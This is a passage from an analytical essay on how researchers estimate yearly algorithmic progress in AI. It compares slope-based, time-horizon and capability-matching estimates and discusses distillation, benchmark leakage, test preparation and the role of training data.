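A second estimate replaces the capability score with METR's time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, they estimated a slope of 0.454, which means that ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

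Subtracting the growth in compute gave an algorithmic gain of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Unlike the intervals for the Llama families, this one includes uncertainty in the slope. Whitfill and colleagues note that their result closely matches the 3× from the earlier regression on loss, with the advantage that it includes improvements made after pretraining. They caution that a slope estimated from only two families may not apply to other models.

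The estimate is close to the 6× from capability scores, but the two calculations differ more than their results do. In Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizons, each additional capability unit corresponds to a 40-fold longer horizon. On that conversion, a slope of 0.454 is about 0.12 on the capability scale, as flat as LLaMA 3.1's. If capability rose 0.55 units a year, that slope would give a yearly gain of nearly 20×.

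Whitfill and colleagues got a much lower figure because they used a longer period with slower progress. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or only 0.32 capability units a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If they had been doubling every seven months before that, the same calculation would give about 10× for the period after it. METR's researchers had seen signs of a doubling every four months from 2024, which would give about 25×. The 3.5× and 6× estimates therefore agree partly by coincidence, because a slower rise offsets a flatter slope.

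The two estimates also share some evidence, since both use Llama 3.1. Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They describe both families as having little distillation, but Ho and colleagues excluded Qwen 2.5 from their main analysis along with other distilled models. If the smaller Qwen models did learn from a larger one, the slope is too flat and the 3.5× estimate is too high. The time horizons also come from a statistical model, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and argues for a different model.

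### Whether the line is straight

Raw benchmark scores don't rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the highest scores developers could expect at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted S-shaped curves that flatten near the top. At 10^24 FLOP, the attainable score was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

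A straight line for capability predicts S-shaped curves for benchmark scores, because the Rosetta Stone formula converts capability into scores through an S-curve. But Zhang and colleagues chose the S-shape before fitting, and a slightly bent line for capability would produce similar curves. Their results are therefore compatible with a straight line but don't test it closely.

Comparing models within one family is a more direct check. On Epoch AI's current index, Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. Meta trained all three on the same text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. The score rises by 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute between the two smaller models, but by only 4.6 between the two larger ones. The slope appears to flatten as compute grows, but the smallest model's 90% interval runs from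 104 to 121, so the data can't rule out a constant slope.

Whitfill and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off in time horizons and suggest that the shared training text may explain it. The small models were trained on far more text per parameter than is optimal for their compute, so they performed worse than that compute would allow. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to calculate the least compute that could have reached the same loss, then repeated the fit. One common slope then explained 0.949 of the variation, up from 0.906.

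The same correction brings the Llama 3.1 index scores closer to a straight line, with slopes of about 8.2 and 4.9 points instead of 10.8 and 4.6. It also lowers the slope across the whole family from 8 points to 7. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, with compute growing fivefold, that one-point change raises the estimated gain from 11× to 20×. Ho and colleagues don't describe making this correction, and it would probably raise their estimate too.

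When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the share of variation explained rose again, to 0.972. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, and they call the improvement weak evidence of diminishing returns. But switching from a straight line to this curve raised their estimate of how long a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth would delay week-long time horizons from two years to seven.

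If returns to compute do diminish, a slope from the Llama models is too steep for larger frontier models, and 6× is too low, though it's hard to say by how much. Using only the last step in the Llama 3.1 family, 4.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, would give more than 200× a year. I wouldn't take that number seriously, but it shows how the estimate grows when the older method's curve flattens. If the curve levelled off completely below the new model's score, no amount of compute would bring the old method up to that score, and the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value.

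The slope may also change as algorithms improve, as Gundlach and colleagues found for loss in small models. Suppose the newest methods have a slope of 0.20 and a researcher assumes 0.168. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and nobody improves the methods further, capability rises by 0.30 units a year. The researcher expects only 0.25 from compute and counts the remaining 0.05 as algorithmic progress of about 1.3× a year.

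*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the experiments conclusive evidence against a model in which the gain is the same at every scale. That is too strong, because Gundlach's team worked far below the frontier, but the possibility that the gain depends on scale matters for forecasts. The paper considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a ceiling set by training compute. Progress could then be fast while compute kept growing, but stop if compute stopped growing.

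Ho and colleagues have a little evidence on this. They compared models released at different times that used nearly the same compute, which requires no assumption about the slope. Capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, slightly faster than the 0.3 in their main estimate. If slopes had become steeper over time, the rise should be larger at higher levels of compute, but there is no clear pattern:

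| Training compute (FLOP) | Rise in capability, units a year |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 | 0.4–1.6 |
| 3.5 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.1–0.3 |
| 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 | 0.4–0.8 |
| 1.8 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^25 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 3.5 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 |

The last row comes from only three models at each level. Ho and colleagues say they don't have enough data to test whether the gain depends on scale, and their main estimate assumes it doesn't.

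### Stretching the capability scale

Even if the line is straight on the Rosetta Stone scale, it might curve on another scale that ranks the models in the same order. A scale that stretched some score ranges more than others would change the estimate, because the slope and the recent pace of progress come from different parts of the scale. The Llama models that determine the slope have index scores of 129 or less, while the frontier reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

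If all distances above the Llama models should be 50% larger, with the models, their compute and their ranking unchanged, the Llama slope stays at 0.168, but the frontier rises by 0.83 units a year instead of 0.55. The estimated gain then goes from 6× to 30×. If those distances should instead be a third smaller, the gain falls from 6× to 2×.

An estimate that matches models of equal capability avoids this problem. If a new model scores the same as an older one that used ten times as much compute, their scores stay equal under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, and the new model still used a tenth of the compute. The comparison doesn't depend on a slope, as long as equal scores mean equal ability.

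## Matching later, cheaper models to earlier ones

To estimate a yearly rate of progress by matching models, researchers pick a level of capability and measure how fast the lowest compute used to reach it has fallen. They plot each new record low against the model's release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of a line fitted to those points gives the yearly reduction. The line is often fitted to only a handful of models.

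### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this method on image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. AlexNet reached this accuracy after 90 passes through the training images. They trained later networks from public code and counted the compute each one used to match it.

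EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass took half as much computation. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year. For the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, it halved every 17 months.

Small choices in training affected the total gain. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also found that changing the learning rate more smoothly during training often raised a network's measured efficiency by 2–4×, with no meaningful effect on its final accuracy. Over seven years, though, such differences matter little to the yearly rate, since a total gain of 30× is still 1.6× a year.

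Two months after its system for the video game Dota 2 won a major match, OpenAI trained a new version to the same skill with 5 times less compute. At that pace, the yearly gain would be about 16,000×. Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing this result with the one for image recognition, since it came from a single research group over a very short time. The original system also needed some of its compute because the game kept changing during the ten months of training.

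### Language models in capability bands

Ho and colleagues used matching to check their slope-based estimate of 6× a year. They divided their capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band they started with the first model whose compute they knew, then added every later model that used less compute than all the earlier ones. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line.

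From the weakest band to the strongest, the yearly reductions were 5×, 3×, 400×, 300×, 10×, 40×, 20×, 10×, 2× and 2×. The median is 10×, but the results vary too much for it to be very informative. The 400× and 300× results are also far from independent, because their bands overlap by two thirds.

Models within a band still differ in capability. With the slope of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues used elsewhere, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute. If the first model in a band is near the top and a later model trained with less compute is near the bottom, much of the apparent reduction in compute comes from the later model's lower capability. Narrower bands would reduce this error but would contain too few models. Ho and colleagues call the method quite unreliable and have slightly more confidence in the slope-based estimate.

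They also give an example of how a short interval can inflate an annual rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about 5 times less training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

OpenAI's methods were probably already more efficient than xAI's when both companies were training their models, since algorithms clearly didn't improve fivefold that month. Errors in the compute estimates also distort the yearly rate more when the models are closer together in time. If the ratio between two models' compute is wrong by a factor of 2, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of about 4,000 for models a month apart, 2 for models a year apart, and 1.26 for models three years apart.

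Four pairs of models show the range. The first two have similar or better scores on MMLU, and the others on broader sets of tests:

| Earlier model | Later model | Time apart | Fall in compute | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Qwen-14B | 18 months | 2.3× | 1.7× |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | 5.9× | at least 2.8× |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 months | 11× | 46× |
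| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 1 month | 5× | 244 million× |

Most of the variation in the last column comes from the length of the interval, because the reductions in compute differ by less than a factor of 5. However, these pairs are not a random sample, and progress may have been faster in the later years.

### Scher's estimate of 16× to 60×

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, used matching as his main method in the institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. His models date from March 2023 to September 2025. He set thresholds five points apart on the index. For each threshold, he found the models that scored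 at least that high with less compute than any earlier model that had done so, and fitted a line through them.

| Minimum score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
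| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median reduction is 16×. The other headline figure, about 60×, is a weighted average of the reductions on a log scale. Scher chose the weights by judgment and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above. The average depends heavily on the 30,000× reduction at a score of 45, and without it the same weights give about 25×.

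The median is more robust, though it also changes with the data. It fell to 13× when Scher used only the compute estimates that Epoch AI marks as confident, and rose to 70× when he included even the most speculative ones. His best guess, which also took other studies into account, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Several features of the method probably make the savings look too large. One is that the data leave out earlier, weaker models that lacked either a score or a compute estimate. As a result, GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 or 20. The line for a minimum score of 5 therefore starts with a model far more capable than necessary, and a small model that barely passes 5 counts as having caught up with GPT-4.

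The method also selects for models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated, because they are likely to set false records. An overestimate usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach its level. In early versions of the analysis, mistaken compute figures for two small models helped push the result to around 200×. Scher corrected those figures, but smaller errors are harder to notice.

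He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with 11 times less training compute, a pace close to the 60× trend. But the newer model reasons at length before answering. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so the extra computation in use offset some of the reduction in training compute. Alibaba also used distillation for its Qwen3 models. However, the two models were about equally capable before their final stages of training, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain.

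### Inefficient first models

One critic objected that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Meta and xAI were widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for less efficient methods. If so, the next company to reach the same score would seem to need far less compute because of algorithmic progress, even if its methods were not new. The critic suggested separate estimates for catching up with companies like these and with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The problem is a simple case of the selection bias Whitfill described, in which a developer's choice of compute depends on the quality of its algorithms.

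Scher replied that neither model was essential to his result. The lines for minimum scores of 30, 35 and 40 included neither and still gave reductions of 16× to 26× a year. When he removed both models from the data, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, but thought the average had dropped a lot for only two models being removed, and preferred the median.

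The general concern remains, because other companies' methods also differ in efficiency. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 but had apparently used much less compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about algorithmic progress, compares three model families from 2021 and 2023, none of which used distillation. It finds more than tenfold differences in the compute they needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Differences that large between developers can easily be mistaken for a year or more of progress.

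The line for a score of 25 also has a problem at its other end. It starts with Llama 3.1-405B, and one of the models that steepen it, EXAONE 4.0, has only 1.2 billion parameters. It is hard to believe that a model less than a three-hundredth the size of Llama 3.1-405B is as capable outside the tests.

In the end, Scher and the critic disagreed little about the rate. Both forecast how much less compute would be needed a year later to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025. Scher's central guess was 20 times less, and the critic's was about 13 times less. The critic expected such figures to overstate real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, but agreed that 3× a year was too low an estimate for catching up to an existing model.

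### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher says he measured *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a known capability falls after some developer first reaches it. *Frontier* progress is how much new algorithms improve the best models that developers can train with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress affects how soon smaller companies, or people who want to misuse AI, can afford a capability. Forecasts of how far AI could advance without more hardware depend on frontier progress.

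Followers have an advantage because they know the goal is achievable and can copy methods others have already tested. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, even though little information was public.

Progress at the frontier can also be faster than progress in matching earlier models. Hernandez and Brown point out that their 44× estimate leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself. No earlier system had performed as well, and scaling one up to AlexNet's level might have taken a vast amount of compute. They guess that an older game-playing method, scaled up, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Nobody observes such savings because nobody trains the older systems at that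 scale.

A smaller example in their data is VGG-11, a later network than AlexNet. It used 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so the matching method counts it as a step backward. But when fully trained, VGG-11 classified about 87% of the photographs correctly, compared with AlexNet's 79%, an improvement that matching at AlexNet's accuracy doesn't measure.

### What distillation saves

Distillation widens the difference between the two kinds of progress. In the classic form, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible output. Many developers instead have the teacher write large amounts of text and train the student on that. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the usual figures leave out the compute used to train and run the teacher.

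Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP, then uses 10^25 FLOP to train a student on the teacher's outputs, and the student gets the same score. Matching the two models by score gives a tenfold saving, but the company used at least 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total to produce the student, and it still can't train anything better than the teacher. Another company with access to the teacher's outputs would get the saving, because it wouldn't have to train the teacher itself.

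*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer spends on the way to the final system, largely because of distillation. That would remove the apparent saving in the example. Scher argues that estimates of catch-up progress should include distilled models, since followers will in practice learn from existing models. For estimates of frontier progress, it makes more sense to exclude distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did in their main analysis.

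Distilled models are hard to leave out because companies often don't disclose distillation and because it has no clear boundary. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a GPT model to create training examples for a small model that converts documents into clean text. The small model then converts a huge collection of documents, and the developer trains a new model on the result. It is not obvious whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

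The size of the saving depends on the test. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with these results on a mathematics contest (AIME), the MATH problems and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA:

| Model | Parameters in use (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
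| Distilled | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores 22 points lower on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch tentatively concludes that the reduction across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, and doubts that it reaches tenfold.

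Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, which would make followers seem closer to the leading models than they are. The followers are usually open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

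Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that between January and May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. This lag doesn't measure the rate of algorithmic progress, because developers of open models can catch up by using more compute as well as by using it more efficiently.

### A comparison over five years

The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which gave 2–5× a year, avoids the problem of short intervals because the models came out about five years apart. An error of a factor of 2 in their relative compute would change the yearly rate by only about 15%. The 2–5× range compounds to a total gain of between about 30× and 3,000× over the five years.

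This is not a true match, though, because the two models used about the same compute but reached different scores on a single benchmark. Epoch AI still needed a slope relating score to compute to convert the difference in scores into a difference in compute.

The two models used that compute very differently. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, GPT-3's training compute would be enough to train such a model on roughly 14 trillion tokens. If some of gpt-oss-20b's training text came from stronger models, part of the gain is due to distillation, and 2–5× overestimates frontier progress.

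### Epoch AI's survey of the estimates

In February 2026 Anson Ho collected the published estimates for Epoch AI. These are the main ones that cover a whole year of progress:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on pretraining loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Capability scores, with the slope from model families | 6× | 2–50× |
| Capability scores, with compute and date fitted together | 20× | 7–40× |
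| Matching by capability band | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher's matching | 16× (his own guess: 20×) | 2–200× |
| Time horizons | 3× | 2–40× |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, the one for capability bands is the spread between bands, and Scher's is a personal judgment. The central figures also measure different things. The two estimates of 3× use data that go back to 2012 and 2019, and the one based on loss leaves out any gains made after pretraining. The four higher estimates use benchmark scores, mostly from 2023 to 2025, which include some of the gains from reasoning models. Part of the difference between the estimates may therefore reflect faster recent progress rather than error.

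Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He is wary of matching because a few data points can produce absurd rates. He is also wary of the statistical models because they assume a particular relationship between compute, capability and time. He still thinks the agreement between approaches supports several-fold gains, but the approaches aren't independent. The four higher estimates all use Epoch AI's compute figures, for many of the same models, so a mistake in those figures would affect all four.

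None of the estimates fully captures progress in post-training, the stages after pretraining, because companies publish little about how much compute they use there. Scher left out post-training compute because he assumed it was less than a tenth of the total for most of his models. This understates the training compute of models such as Grok 4, which used a lot of it in post-training. If newer models generally use more post-training compute, matching them to older ones overstates the reduction in compute.

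Ho's best guess of 10× a year covers all training compute, including post-training. He reduces it slightly because developers tune models to benchmarks, and he says he might give different numbers on another day. His 80% interval runs from 2× to 50× a year, which over three years would compound to a total gain of between 8× and 125,000×.

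## Whether scores from different years measure the same thing

Every estimate based on benchmark scores assumes that models with equal scores are equally capable, even if developers trained them years apart. When a newer model scores higher with the same compute, it may have learned more from that compute. It may also have trained on more questions like those on the test. If so, a little training on such questions could raise the older model's score to match, and the compute-equivalent gain would mostly measure test preparation.

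### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because technical reports from around then began to describe practices that bring training closer to the tests. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and Google and Meta chose the training mix for Gemma and Llama 3 by checking its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers call such practices *training on the test task*. They don't consider this cheating, since the model need not have seen the actual test questions.

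To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *r* is the score from random guessing, *C* is pretraining compute, and *c* is the point where scores begin to rise above chance. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

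They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. This took very little compute compared with pretraining, but the gap almost disappeared on both tests. They also tried the fine-tuned models on five harder tests:

| Test | Gap at equal compute (points) | Gap after the same fine-tuning |
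|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Only the last two gaps remained statistically significant. The fine-tuning may have prepared models poorly for MMLU-Pro, since its questions have ten possible answers and most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four answers per question, the gap after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

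Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the team fine-tuned only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, a lead much like that of the newer models. The lead disappeared after both groups received more of the same training.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. The usual format for ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage in this format. With the answers listed for the model to choose from, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU to the first format cut their lead to 0.8 points. The newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and didn't necessarily know more.

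### What equal preparation does to the gain

If tenfold compute adds 15 points to an MMLU score, a lead of 7.3 points is equivalent to about 3× as much compute, and a lead of 0.5 points to less than 1.1× as much. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute, with and without the newer models, and found that fine-tuning shrank the area between the two curves about sixfold.

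Fine-tuning also affects how steeply scores rise with compute. Before fine-tuning, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU until about 10^22 FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Without fine-tuning, extra compute would therefore appear to hardly help these models, and that flat slope would inflate the estimated compute-equivalent gain. In an extreme case, every model in Pythia, an open family from 2022, scored no better than chance before fine-tuning, but afterwards they improved with compute much as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

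I think this is strong evidence that preparation explains most of the gap on these two tests, though some real progress may remain. In a related regression, the standard error for GSM8K was 3.2 points, so the study could have missed an improvement of several points. The newer models also tended to be small for the amount of text they were trained on, which should have made them somewhat worse for their compute. If they still matched the older models, better methods may have made up the difference.

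The result is also limited to models trained with at most about 10^24 FLOP, the latest from mid-2024. Most models in capability indexes have been through instruction tuning, but this hadn't fully evened out how well models were prepared for the benchmarks. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and the same fine-tuning cut those leads to 0.1 and 2.7.

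### Later models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models already tuned for reasoning. They first looked for a better way to prepare models, because the choice of practice data can greatly affect scores. One small model's accuracy on a set of MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which reasoning dataset they fine-tuned it on.

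Wang and Heckel's alternative starts with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. The model then trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers. It answers each question many times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained it on half of a test and scored it on the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

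In the published results, reasoning-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After every version had the same preparation, the difference almost disappeared, except for a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which kept an advantage. But the preparation is itself reinforcement learning, the technique used to make many of the tuned versions, so the experiment shows that this base model could reach similar scores with a small amount of such training. It is weaker evidence that reasoning training adds nothing, especially for much larger models that developers train this way for far longer.

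Another check comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fitted curves to the best scores at each level of pretraining compute in one period and tested them on the next. The last period ended in March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the attainable score at a given compute hardly changed, but on the hardest MATH problems it kept rising. Most of these comparisons were between neighbouring quarters, so a gain of 3× a year would be easy to miss, because it is only about 1.3× a quarter.

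Their later test is more informative. They evaluated another 2,400 open models, some released as late as March 2026, and the best mostly stayed within the old curves except on MATH. On the other tests, open models seem to have gained little at a given pretraining compute. The curves follow the top 2% of scores, which probably belong to models that were thoroughly prepared for the tests in every period. Some of the advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed by fine-tuning may therefore never have affected this comparison.

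### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Leakage differs from practice in that the actual questions or answers end up in the training text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leakage as one of two reasons the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The benchmark has 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, and hidden tests check its fix.

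OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced that setting.

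The other reason was faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, for example by requiring a function name that the description never gave. Others checked for features that the description left out. If none of the roughly 82 faulty problems could be solved without leaked knowledge, a perfect model that had no such knowledge would score about 84%. The best reported score, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, was already close to that limit.

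Leaked questions and faulty tests bias estimates of algorithmic progress in opposite directions. Leaks can raise the scores only of models trained after the questions became public, so they make newer models look more efficient. Faulty tests lower the strongest models' scores most, which makes recent progress look slower. SWE-bench Verified had both problems, and nobody has worked out which had the larger effect.

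Leaks are also hard to detect from scores alone. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if the questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, had leaked, models released after the contest should score higher on it than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.15), and a modest leak remains possible.

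Another common check is whether a model does worse on questions about material published after its training data ends. *Test of Time* (2025) shows that the result depends on how the questions are written. Scores didn't drop for newer scientific papers when a language model wrote multi-step questions from them, but most of the tested models showed a visible drop when the questions asked for missing words from the text of the same papers. The absence of a drop is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't seen the material.

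Even a sound test without leaks can favour models from a particular time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models generalise better between nearby years of text than between distant ones. It also examines how well past results predict later performance across 12 datasets with dated questions, and in the examples it presents, older results predict less well. An old model may therefore do badly on a recent test partly because its training text is out of date, which has little to do with how efficiently it learned.

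### Crediting better data

Loss is a poor measure of the benefit of better training data because it depends heavily on how closely a model's training text resembles the test text. A model trained on textbooks instead of ordinary web pages may answer more science questions correctly but predict web pages less well. Benchmark scores can capture the improvement in science, but they also rise when developers choose training data because it resembles the benchmark.

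DataComp-LM, a public project from 2024, isolates the effect of data. Participants start from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text, choose which text to keep or how to mix it, train models with standard recipes, and compare them on 53 tests. The project's most successful filter was a simple program that looked for text resembling a set of good examples, including explanations from Reddit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that the developers had found those examples by trying candidates and checking benchmark scores, so the filter was already indirectly tuned to the tests.

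The 2025 study also targeted benchmarks, and did so openly. Its team removed text that overlapped with the test questions, then selected web pages that resembled the practice questions of ten standard benchmarks. They trained more than 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Models trained on the selected pages reached the same scores with 2.1 times less compute than those trained on DataComp-LM's best dataset, and 4.7 times less than those trained on unfiltered text. This implies that DataComp-LM's filter reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2. The models did best on the targeted benchmarks, but their broader abilities suffered somewhat.

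The results are also consistent with the idea that aggressive filtering helps less as compute grows. Keeping the best 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP, but the team's trend suggested keeping about 30% at 10^23 FLOP.

### How much of the progress is data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He considers the architecture and training setup of Qwen3 and Llama 2 practically identical, and he attributes Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to training data that is larger and much closer to the tasks people measure. He suspects that Llama 2 would be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that.

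Millidge admits that he is arguing mainly from experience, without detailed evidence. To settle the question, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took published model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The newest was the OLMo-2 recipe with UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web collection. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

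| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. That is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, since independent gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would multiply to about 44×, three times the joint gain they measured. Either the gains overlap or the measurements are less precise than they appear.

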